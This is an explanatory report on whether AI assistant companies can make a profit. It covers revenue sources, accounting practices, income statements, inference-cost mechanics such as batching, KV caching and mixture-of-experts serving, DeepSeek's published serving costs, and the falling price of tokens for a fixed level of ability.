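# Whether AI assistants can make a profit: inference costs, prices, user share and the return on investment

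## How AI assistants earn and spend money

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Each runs on a large language model, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers (its parameters) that produces text. Each answer requires computation on specialised chips in a data centre, which costs money even when the user pays nothing. Companies that build assistants also spend heavily developing the next model before they know how much revenue it will bring in, and they sign contracts lasting many years for data-centre capacity.

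The companies differ in how long they can bear a loss. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, earn their money mainly from their models and rely on investors to cover their losses. Google, Microsoft and Meta have profits from search, office software, cloud computing and social networks, and can run an assistant at a loss for years if it protects those businesses. Developers of open-weight models, such as the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish their models' parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them. Other firms can then sell access to these models, and the developers may receive none of the revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic but also supply it with computing, invest in it and buy its models (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

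Outsiders know much more about the finances of some AI companies than of others. Anthropic filed a prospectus for a stock-market listing in October 2026, and Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, call it the first largely audited look at the finances of a leading AI company. Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's finances comes from press reports on documents for its investors. Google, Microsoft and Meta publish audited accounts, but their assistants are a small part of the totals.

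### Tokens, inference and training

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. It takes in the user's question as input tokens and produces the answer as output tokens, one at a time. Each output token needs another round of computation.

Developers pay for models by the token. *Anthropic*, a profile by the market-research firm Sacra, lists Sonnet 5.5, one of the cheaper Claude models, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 1,000-token question and a 1,000-token answer cost a developer 1.2 cents. The input usually also includes the earlier conversation and any documents the user has attached, which raises the cost. An agent, meaning an assistant that works through a task in many steps, may call the model dozens or hundreds of times before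 it finishes.

Training is the computation that produces or improves a model before a company serves it to users. Its cost doesn't depend on how many people end up using the model. Companies also run many experiments around the final training run, and much of this work never leads to a product, so estimates of what a model cost depend heavily on what they include. For example, the final run for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took less computation than the run for GPT-4.5, but the whole of GPT-5's development, including experiments, probably took more, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing.

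Each additional user costs an AI company more than an ordinary software company because of inference, the computation an assistant does to answer each question. Once a firm has written a word processor, another customer costs it a little storage and some support, and heavy users cost about as much as light ones. Chips that are busy with some users' questions have less capacity for others, so an AI company with many more users needs more chips, and a person who asks twice as much costs roughly twice as much. Under a flat monthly price, the company can lose money on its heaviest users.

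### Where the money comes from

Subscriptions are the most familiar source of revenue. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee, such as $20 for the basic paid version of Claude, and can use the assistant more than a free user can. Companies buy similar plans for their staff and pay per employee.

Developers and businesses can also send requests through an API, an interface meant for other software, and they usually pay per token. A law firm's contract-checking tool may run on Claude or GPT without the lawyers seeing either name. This revenue depends on how much customers use the models, so a customer's spending can multiply even if it hires nobody. Usage-based sales brought Anthropic 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's account of its filing.

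Advertising is a newer source of revenue. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), so it earns some money from people who would never subscribe.

AI companies also sell their models through cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer these models to businesses that already rent computing from them, and keep part of the price. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes from these sales. Strauss and O'Reilly object that Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays each cloud company.

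Cloud sales also make companies hard to compare. Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that Anthropic records the customer's full payment as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a model, the cloud company keeps $20, and computing costs $40 (all invented figures). Either method leaves the model maker with $40, but that is 40% of revenue under Anthropic's method and 50% under OpenAI's, which counts only $80 as revenue. Press figures for OpenAI's annualized revenue fell from $70 billion in September 2026 to $50 billion in October because the higher figure had restated its sales using Anthropic's method.

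### Where the money goes

Serving free users costs an AI company more as it becomes more popular, but unlike inference for paying users, this spending doesn't rise in step with sales. It brings in only advertising income and revenue from users who later decide to pay. For a company with a mass audience, the expense is large. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis based on press reports, estimates that free users accounted for 40 to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025.

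Spending on training and research covers computing for experiments and training runs, and researchers' pay. A company that stopped this spending could keep selling its existing models, but its customers would leave. Lorica (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO* that models Anthropic had released in the six months before September 2026 accounted for more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue.

Staff and sales are the costs that any software company would recognise: engineers who keep the service running, salespeople, marketing, lawyers, offices.

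Compute commitments are harder to classify. These are contracts to pay for computing capacity in future years, often whether or not the company uses it. Companies sign them because chips and power are scarce and capacity rented at short notice is expensive. Anthropic gave $5.0 billion of short-term compute as a main reason for its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A commitment generally stays out of the income statement until the capacity arrives, and then counts as inference or training, depending on what the company runs on it. Customers make no matching commitment, and many can leave at any time, a concern raised in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

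### A simplified income statement

Take an invented company that sells subscriptions and API access, has free users and carries no advertising. Its year looks like this:

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 |
| Inference for paying users | −40 |
| Inference for free users | −20 |
| Customer support and payment fees | −5 |
| Gross profit | 35 |
| Staff outside research, sales, offices | −25 |
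| Training and research, including researchers' pay | −60 |
| Operating profit | −50 |

Suppose the $100 million came from 10 billion paid answers at one cent each, and the computing for each answer cost 0.4 cents. The company kept 0.6 cents per answer, an inference margin of 60%. Inference margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting only the cost of the computing that served paying customers.

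Cost of revenue, here $65 million, is what a company spends to deliver what it sold. Gross margin, here 35%, is the share of revenue left after that cost. Sevilla and colleagues say 60 to 80% is typical for software companies and put OpenAI's margin at about 30% in the last months of 2025.

Gross margin depends partly on accounting choices, mostly about free users. If the invented company treats its free version as advertising and books the $20 million under marketing, its gross margin rises to 55% but its total spending stays the same. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's reported sales and marketing figure for the first half of 2025 included inference for free users, because it was otherwise too large to be consistent with the year before. The compute and infrastructure figure in Anthropic's prospectus covers training as well as serving customers, so nobody can calculate a gross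 margin from that line alone.

Operating profit is what remains after all running costs, including research, training, sales and staff, but before financing and tax. The company has $10 million left after paying all running costs except training and research, which cost $60 million, so it ends the year with an operating loss of $50 million. A company can therefore make money on every answer it sells and still have an operating loss equal to half its revenue.

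More customers could end the company's losses, but not if research spending grows as fast as sales. If paid answers double while free use, staff and research stay as they are, revenue is $200 million, costs are $195 million, and the company makes a $5 million profit. If it also doubles its research budget, it loses $55 million, which is more than it lost before, even though it sells twice as many answers at the same margin. OpenAI's revenue grew by around 50% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, but its operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to press reports that Landymore summarises.

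### Run-rate revenue, and losses without cash

AI companies often announce run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. The software developer Willison (2026) describes the usual method as multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12. Suppose the invented company took in $10 million, $20 million, $30 million and $40 million in the four quarters of a year, including $15 million in December. Its revenue for the year is $100 million, but its run-rate revenue at the end of December is $180 million. It will take in $180 million over the next year only if its monthly revenue averages as much as in December. The gap between annual and run-rate revenue can be wide at a fast-growing company. Anthropic ended 2025 with run-rate revenue of about $9 billion, while its revenue for the year was $4.6 billion.

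Companies calculate annualized revenue differently. In another post, Willison (2026) quotes Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who reported, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription income. Usage-based customers can cut their spending from one week to the next, so this method can overstate a year's sales if those 28 days were unusually busy.

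An accounting loss differs from the cash a company spends. Suppose the invented company had an operating loss of $50 million, including $15 million of wages paid in shares, which are an expense but take no cash. In December, customers paid it $5 million for subscriptions covering the following year, which is cash but not yet revenue. Its operations therefore used only $30 million of cash. On the last day of December, it also bought $40 million of servers, which it will record as an expense gradually as they age. In total, $70 million left the bank.

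Financing can also produce losses on paper. Young companies often borrow through notes that later convert into shares. When the company's value rises, the notes become more valuable too, and the company may have to record the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Lorica attributes most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 to such revaluations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who goes through the whole prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), points out that Anthropic's cash flow over the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

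Operating profit excludes these revaluations, so it is the better guide to the business itself. Companies also often quote an "adjusted" operating profit, which excludes pay in shares as well. According to Sacra's summary, Anthropic's unaudited figures for the third quarter of 2026 give an adjusted margin of 15% and an ordinary operating margin of −3%. A charge for matching donations accounts for part of the difference. Pay in shares uses no cash, but it leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the company.

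### Three questions about profit

Whether AI assistants can make a profit is really three questions, and a yes to one does not settle the next.

1. Does an answer earn more than it costs? This depends on the price of a token, the computing behind it, and how many free answers the paid ones have to carry.

2. Does a model earn back its development? One year's income statement cannot settle this, because much of the research in any year goes into models that come out later. If the invented company's current model cost $30 million to develop the year before, this year's gross profit of $35 million has already covered it, and the loss comes from spending $60 million on the successor. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both described their businesses in roughly this way. Sevilla and colleagues tried the argument on GPT-5 and concluded that OpenAI probably did not earn back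 the cost in the four months before a newer model replaced it.

3. Does the capital earn a return? Investors could have put their money elsewhere, so getting it back is not enough for them, and the commitments to future capacity are much larger than anything the companies earn today. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, reckons that Anthropic's annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has agreed to spend on computing.

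## What it costs to answer a query

A chip in a data centre costs its owner or renter about the same per hour whether it writes one token or millions. The cost of an answer therefore depends mainly on how many answers the chip can produce in that hour. Companies that serve models can raise this number in several ways, some of which slow down each answer and some of which only work with a lot of users.

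### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the example of an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. A prompt of that length could be a question together with the earlier conversation and a short document. The rack runs Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters.

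The chips first read the prompt, a stage called prefill. They process all 8,000 tokens in parallel, so they load the parameters from memory once and do a great deal of arithmetic with them. For each token, the model also computes numbers, called keys and values, that it will need when processing later tokens. The chips store these in the KV cache, which serves as the model's memory of the conversation. Kimi K2.6 needs about 280 megabytes of cache for 8,000 tokens.

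The model writes its answer one token at a time, a stage called decode, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips must read the parameters from memory again (500 gigabytes in the compressed format that Epoch AI assumes), along with the whole conversation cache. The arithmetic for a single token takes little time by comparison, so the chips spend most of this stage waiting for memory.

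This makes output tokens more expensive than input tokens. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, estimated that an Nvidia H100 chip uses about 17% of its arithmetic capacity while Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, generates output, and probably 50% or more while it processes input. An input token should then cost about a third as much as an output token. The gap in prices is now wider, with Willison listing both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

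Long conversations are expensive because the cache grows with every token and the chips have to read all of it to produce each new one. Mistral Large 2 stores about 360 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 36 gigabytes, almost half the memory of an H100. Erdil calculated that if a chip costs $2 an hour, reading those 36 gigabytes for each new token costs $6.06 per million output tokens, before any other expense. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, which makes it roughly six times cheaper in such conversations. Even with a compressed cache, Epoch AI estimates that the same chips running Kimi K2.6 produce about one-fortieth as many output tokens when prompts are 128,000 tokens long as when they are 8,000.

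### How companies cut the cost

**Batching** means serving many users at once. The chips read the parameters a single time and use them to write one token for everybody in the batch. For the 8,000-token prompt and 1,000-token answer, Epoch AI's estimates give this formula for the time the rack needs to serve B users:

time in milliseconds = the larger of (869 + 0.5 × B) and (1.5 × B)

The 869 milliseconds are the time it takes to read the parameters about a thousand times, and they stay the same however many users there are. Each user adds half a millisecond of reading from the conversation cache and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. The chips can read and calculate at the same time, so only the longer of the two counts. Putting different numbers of users into the formula gives:

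| Users served at once | Time to serve all of them | Output tokens per second | Cost per token, relative to the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 580 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 6 |
| 870 | 1.31 s | 667,000 | 1 |
| 1,740 | 2.61 s | 667,000 | 1 |

Serving a hundred users at once instead of one makes each wait 6% longer and cuts the cost per token by almost 99%. Beyond about 870 users, the chips' arithmetic speed is the limit, and a bigger batch slows answers without lowering the cost per token. Real performance is worse than the formula predicts, because the formula ignores delays in passing data between chips. After comparing a fuller version of its model with 111 real test runs, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the rack's output from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

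**Mixture-of-experts models** do less arithmetic for each token because much of the model is divided into blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, according to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025).

The saving in memory reads is harder to get. Different users' tokens go to different experts, so a batch soon needs nearly all of them. If a token uses one expert in every s, and tokens choose experts at random, a batch of b tokens needs this share of the experts on average:

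1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

DeepSeek's models use 8 of 256 experts in each layer, so s is 32. One token uses 3% of the experts, ten tokens use 27%, and a hundred use 96%. With a hundred users, the chips read almost the whole model but do very little arithmetic with it. Aleph Alpha concludes that these models need many more users than ordinary ones to reach the same economies of scale. DeepSeek spreads the experts over 144 chips while the model writes its answer, so each chip holds only a few experts and handles the tokens that need them from a very large batch. A small company hosting the same model for a few hundred customers can't do this nearly as well.

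**Prompt caching** avoids reading the same text twice. The company keeps the conversation cache after an answer, and when a new request starts with the same text, the chips load the stored numbers and skip that part of the prefill. Agents benefit most, because at each step they send back everything they have done so far. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents a test built from 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request in its DeepSeek runs had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. More than 95% of the input in such work can come from a cache. OpenAI charges $0.40 per million cached input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, a twentieth of the ordinary price.

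The numbers stored in a cache take up fast memory that the chips also need for current users, so companies move some of them to ordinary memory or disks. Caching is usually still worthwhile. In one case that Quilici and colleagues describe, fetching a cache from ordinary memory gave 82% more output than reading the text again. A cached conversation still slows down writing, because the chips have to read the cache for every new token.

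Two other methods reduce the memory traffic directly. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so one reading of the parameters can yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this multiplies total output by 1.6 to 2. Quantisation rounds the parameters so that each takes fewer bits. In Erdil's calculations for Llama 3 70B, going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 cuts the cost per million tokens from $0.70 to $0.23 and speeds up answers, but too much rounding can make a model less accurate.

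**Specialised chips** are another way to reduce the memory problem. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that an ordinary graphics chip can handle both reading and writing because it has a lot of computing power for the first and a lot of fast memory for the second. But the two stages use the chip so differently that part of it is often idle. DeepSeek runs them on separate groups of servers, and the next step is to use a different kind of chip for each. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, argue for mixing chips in this way because agents need so much memory.

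Groq, an American chip company, went furthest in designing for speed. Its chips read memory at up to 80 terabytes per second, against 3.3 for an H100, but each holds only about 230 megabytes, so it takes about 300 of them to hold a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits. Erdil found that Groq was generally two to three times as fast as the fastest service on Nvidia chips. This is far less than its 24-fold advantage in memory speed would suggest, because other delays start to matter. OpenAI has since designed its own inference chip, Jalapeño, which outperformed current Nvidia chips on several measures in the first published results.

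### Why faster answers cost more

A user who wants tokens quickly needs to share the chips with fewer people. In the table above, users in a batch of 100 get their answers 42% faster than users in a batch of 870, but each token costs six times as much. The company can also divide the work among more chips, but the chips then spend more of their time exchanging results.

Erdil's paper for Epoch AI is the most complete public attempt to calculate this trade-off. His model takes the design of a language model and the specifications of a chip, and works out how long one round of computation takes. That time is limited by the speed of arithmetic, of memory and of the connections between chips, and by the delay before each exchange of data begins. The model then tries many combinations of chip numbers and batch sizes to find the lowest cost per token at each speed, which produces a curve of cost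 against speed.

The delay in sending data between chips turned out to be the most important limit on speed for short conversations. Without it, a company could quadruple the speed of its answers every time it doubled the cost per token, without limit. But even a tiny exchange of data takes several millionths of a second to start, and every token requires hundreds of exchanges. Past a certain number of chips, adding more makes answers slower. For DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, Erdil found a maximum of 215 tokens per second for each user, however much the company spends. As a rule of thumb, a model with four times as many parameters runs at half the speed.

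Companies could make cheaper tokens than the ones they sell. Erdil found that 2024 market prices and speeds made sense if customers valued a token roughly in proportion to the cube of its speed, so a token delivered twice as fast was worth about eight times as much to them. He estimated that DeepSeek-V3 would cost $1.10 per million tokens at 116 tokens per second, a speed near what customers wanted.

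Erdil's model agreed reasonably well with the speeds and prices that providers were offering, even though he didn't adjust it to fit the data. It describes the best possible case on chips that Nvidia has since replaced, and it assumes that eight chips share fast links, compared with 72 in today's racks. That should move the curve, but measurements on newer hardware show the same trade-off. In *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips serves DeepSeek R1 for $0.08 per million tokens at 39 tokens per second per user, and for $0.17 at 50, so increasing the speed by about a quarter doubles the cost. On an older AMD chip, the MI325X, the same two speeds cost $0.89 and $1.36.

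The choice of chip matters even more at very high speeds. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* estimates that running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 2026 model with 1.6 trillion parameters, at 200 tokens per second costs $1.41 to $5.92 per million tokens, depending on the Nvidia system. In the long conversations typical of agents, none of the systems tested could reach that speed.

Prices reflect this trade-off. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered "fast modes" that write about 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, explained in a 2026 lecture recorded by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the difference comes mainly from batch size.

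### The cost formula and utilisation

All of these methods change how many tokens the hardware can produce in an hour. The cost of a token follows from that:

cost per token = hourly cost of the hardware / (tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of paid-for capacity doing useful work. Suppose an eight-chip server costs $16 an hour and can write 14,800 tokens per second at full load, or about 53 million an hour.

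| Utilisation | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| 100% | $0.30 |
| 80% | $0.38 |
| 50% | $0.60 |
| 25% | $1.20 |
| 10% | $3.00 |

With the same chips and software, the cost per token is inversely proportional to utilisation, so halving utilisation doubles the cost. A company that pays for its servers around the clock but has customers only during office hours may pay three or four times as much per token as an estimate based on the hardware's specifications.

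*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) found that the cost of a token on identical hardware varied up to 36-fold depending on how often requests arrived. At one request per second, it was as high as $15.25 per million tokens. As requests became more frequent, the cost fell fastest below five per second, where the batches were nearly empty. An earlier test that the paper cites, by the team behind the medical model WiNGPT, missed this range because it started at eight simultaneous requests. In that test, going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests reduced the cost by a factor of 2.6.

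AI companies therefore try to keep their servers busy during quiet hours. They can lower prices at night, as DeepSeek did, or use spare servers for training. Anthropic has reduced customers' usage limits at busy times and encouraged them to work at other times, according to Epoch AI.

### DeepSeek's account of its own servers

Hardly any company publishes what it costs to run its models. DeepSeek did so once, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. It was serving two models, V3 and R1, which reasons at length before it answers. It used 226.75 servers on average, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, and assumed that renting a chip would cost $2 an hour:

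226.75 servers × 8 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072

In that time the models generated 168 billion output tokens, so the cost was $0.52 per million output tokens. This figure assigns the whole cost to output tokens, although the servers also received 608 billion input tokens, 56% of them from a cache.

DeepSeek's other figures allow separate estimates of the cost of input and output tokens. A server handled about 73,700 input tokens per second when reading prompts, or 14,800 output tokens per second when writing answers. At $16 per server-hour, that is about $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. Multiplying these by the day's totals gives about $87,100, almost exactly the bill DeepSeek reported, so the figures are at least consistent.

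On that day there were 3.6 input tokens for every output token. At that ratio, an answer of 500 tokens, or about 375 words, would have come with a prompt of about 1,800 tokens. Together they would have cost about $0.00026, so a dollar would have paid for nearly 3,900 such queries.

The cost was low partly because the answers were slow. Users got 20 to 22 tokens per second, which means each server in the writing group was working on about 700 answers at once. Erdil's estimate of $1.10 for the same kind of model was for answers more than five times as fast.

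Outsiders have come close to repeating the result. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running the model on 96 H100 chips with open-source software, producing 22,300 output tokens per second per server at a cost of $0.20 per million. That is better than DeepSeek's own figure, but the test used 2,000-token prompts and a steady load, whereas DeepSeek's servers handled real users, whose conversations averaged about 5,000 tokens.

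DeepSeek also published a "cost profit margin" of 545%, and this figure is much less solid. It first worked out what the day's tokens would have earned at R1's list prices:

| | Tokens (billion) | Price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 | $0.14 | $47,900 |
| Other input | 266 | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $367,900 |

Total revenue is about $562,000. Subtracting the $87,072 cost leaves about $475,000, which is 545% of the cost. Companies normally state a margin as a share of revenue, which here is 85%.

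DeepSeek never received that revenue, and explained why in the same post. Many of the tokens came from V3, which was priced much lower than R1. People using the website and app paid nothing, and paying customers got a discount at night. DeepSeek did not publish its actual revenue, but chip rental equaled 15.5% of the theoretical total, so the company covered the rental if it collected more than about a sixth of that total.

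The cost figure also favors DeepSeek, because it excludes staff and research and counts servers only while they were answering requests. DeepSeek needed 278 servers at the busiest time, and at night it gave some of them to its researchers. A company with no research to run would have had to pay for all 278 all day, which would have raised the cost by 23%. The post shows that a well-run service could answer questions very cheaply in early 2025, but it is weak evidence of whether DeepSeek made money.

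### A chat answer, a reasoning answer and an hour of agent work

No company has published anything similar for the best models of 2026, so outsiders estimate the cost either by subtracting a guess at the profit from the price or by calculating up from the hardware.

Epoch AI guessed in May 2026 that OpenAI served its GPT models at a gross margin of 50%. The table applies that margin to GPT-6.2 Astra's current prices, though the model's actual margin could be quite different. The chat answer is the same size as in the DeepSeek example, with none of its input cached.

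| | Input tokens | Output tokens | At list price | Cost if half the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 1,800 | 500 | 3.4 cents | 1.7 cents |
| Long reasoning answer | 1,800 | 4,000 | 17 cents | 9 cents |
| One hour of agent work | 17.6 million, 95% cached | 83,000 | $17 | $8.50 |

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and the customer pays for that working as output tokens. The table assumes that a reasoning answer takes eight times as many output tokens as the chat answer. *The Rate Card Stopped Predicting the Bill*, a post by the consultancy Hexaware, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured this ratio between OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and GPT-4o on the same problems. The ratio varies a lot between models and questions. A hard problem that takes 20,000 tokens would cost about 41 cents on the same assumptions.

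The hour of agent work consists of 200 requests, one every 18 seconds, each of the median size that Quilici and colleagues measured. The result depends heavily on the number of requests, which is an assumption. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) uses a busier agent that writes 100 tokens per second continuously. With requests of the same size, that agent would make about 870 an hour, which would cost $74 in total at list prices. Anthropic spent about $22 per agent-hour in an experiment with automated AI researchers, which is close to the estimate for 200 requests.

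The agent uses almost 8,000 times as many tokens as the chat answer but costs only about 500 times as much. Caching explains most of the difference between those two ratios. If OpenAI charged the full price for every input token, the agent's hour would cost $144 instead of $17, or about 4,200 times as much as the chat answer. The rest of the difference comes from the mix of tokens. Output tokens, which cost more than input tokens, make up more than a fifth of the chat answer's total and less than 1% of the agent's. Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that agents used 1,000 times as many tokens on coding tasks as models did in ordinary chat and reasoning about code (Quartz, 2026). Multiplying a chat answer's cost by 1,000 would overstate an agent's bill, because most of the extra tokens are repeated input, which caching makes cheaper.

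Many chat answers also come from smaller models. The same short answer costs 0.9 cents at Claude Sonnet 5.5's list price, a quarter of what it costs at Astra's.

Estimates based on the hardware are much lower. Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 chips running Kimi K2.6 writes 400,000 tokens per second. If each chip cost $4 an hour, a figure chosen here only for illustration, the rack would cost $288 an hour and a million output tokens would cost $0.20, including processing the prompts. Moonshot charges $4 for a million output tokens, twenty times as much, and charges for the prompts as well. Yet Epoch AI also guesses that Moonshot sells the model at close to cost. Both can be true only if Moonshot's servers fall far short of the rack's calculated output, because of older chips, fewer users or faster answers. Otherwise, Moonshot earns much more on each token than Epoch AI supposes.

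The same doubt applies to OpenAI and Anthropic. Half the list price is probably closer to the top than the bottom of the plausible range for a token's cost, since a large company with full batches should get closer to the figures calculated for a rack than a small one. But their models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, which would raise the cost.

### What outsiders cannot see

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the size of their models, and guesses differ severalfold. Quilici and colleagues place Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in the same range as Claude Fable 5. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that the models of 2026 have about 10 trillion. The cost of a query also depends on how many parameters each token uses and how well the model compresses its conversation cache.

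Real chip prices are private too. DeepSeek and Erdil both assumed $2 an hour, close to a public rental price for an H100 at the time. The largest buyers negotiate contracts for years ahead, and Google designs its own chips. For a company that owns its data centres, the hourly cost depends mostly on how many years it expects the chips to last, because most of the spending is upfront. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run.

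Utilisation is the hardest to estimate from outside, since it changes by the hour and depends on how much training a company can fit into quiet periods. Software improvements also make costs hard to estimate. SemiAnalysis reported that within 26 days of DeepSeek V4's release, AMD's engineers made one of the company's chips run the model more than 100 times as fast without changing the chip, so a cost estimate from the first week would have been wrong by two orders of magnitude.

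These errors multiply, so if model size, chip price and utilisation could each be twice as high as the lowest reasonable guess, the highest estimate of a token's cost would be eight times the lowest. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of how many agents based on frontier models could run at once on the memory shipped through 2027 has a similar spread, from 33 million to 171 million. Estimates of a whole company's costs can also change with new information. Sevilla and colleagues raised their estimate of OpenAI's inference costs in March 2026, five weeks after publishing it, partly because of what people familiar with the matter had told them.

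## Falling token costs and growing token use

Buyers can now get a given level of ability from a model for a small fraction of what it cost two years ago, yet they spend more on AI models every year. Splitting the spending into its parts explains how both can be true:

cost of a task = price per token × tokens per task

total spending = cost of a task × number of tasks

Suppose, with invented figures, that a law firm pays for a model to review contracts. A year later it switches to a newer model that costs a tenth as much per token but uses twenty times as many tokens, because it also reads related contracts and checks its own work.

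| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | ÷ 10 |
| Tokens per review | 10,000 | 200,000 | × 20 |
| Cost of a review | $0.10 | $0.20 | × 2 |
| Reviews per month | 1,000 | 3,000 | × 3 |
| Monthly bill | $100 | $600 | × 6 |

Although tokens are ten times cheaper, each review costs twice as much because it uses twenty times as many of them. The reviews are also better, so the firm runs three times as many and its bill grows sixfold.

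### The price of a fixed level of ability

Researchers hold ability fixed when they compare prices by using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In March 2025, Epoch AI published a study of prices on six of them. For each benchmark, it took the score of the best model of its day and found the cheapest model that scored at least as high at each later date. It then fitted a line to those prices to estimate their yearly rate of decline.

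GPT-4 answered 33% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In March 2023 it cost $37.50 per million tokens, averaged over three input tokens for every output token. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash beat that score in May 2024 for $0.13, and Microsoft's Phi 4 did so in December 2024 for $0.12. The fitted trend is a 40-fold drop in price per year, but almost all of the drop came in the first fourteen months.

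Across all the benchmarks and scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The 900-fold figure is extrapolated from only four prices for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, all from models released within seven months. Over that time the price fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12, which is a pace of roughly 900-fold a year.

Epoch AI also left out reasoning models, because they write so many more tokens that their price per token is a poor guide to what a question costs. That was reasonable in early 2025, but it limits how well the study applies to 2026, when most of the best models reason before they answer.

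*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the cost of running a whole benchmark has fallen for a given score. It calculates the cost by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time, and it focuses on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. In the March 2026 revision, which uses data from April 2024 to November 2025, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME, a set of competition maths problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, was 4.7-fold, but it was based on 13 data points, which were too few to rule out no fall.

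How fast costs fall also depends on how hard the questions are for current models. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold a year among the best scorers and 1.7-fold among the weakest. The cost of a given level of ability falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it.

In an update to Epoch AI's earlier work, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that prices have fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023, on five benchmarks covering maths, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They estimate that the price of computing has fallen only a sixth as fast.

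### Hardware, algorithms and margins

A price can fall because the seller's costs fall or because the seller accepts less profit. Gundlach and colleagues separated the two using open-weight models. Many companies can sell the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to cost. The researchers therefore treated the fall in open-weight prices as a fall in cost, and the extra fall in the price of other models as lower profit margins. They then divided the fall in cost by an estimate of how much cheaper hardware had become, and attributed the remainder to better algorithms.

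Their published rates give this breakdown, in which the three causes multiply to the total:

| Yearly fall due to | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43-fold | 1.43-fold |
| Better algorithms | 3.22-fold | 3.28-fold |
| Thinner margins | 1.15-fold | 2.49-fold |
| All three | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

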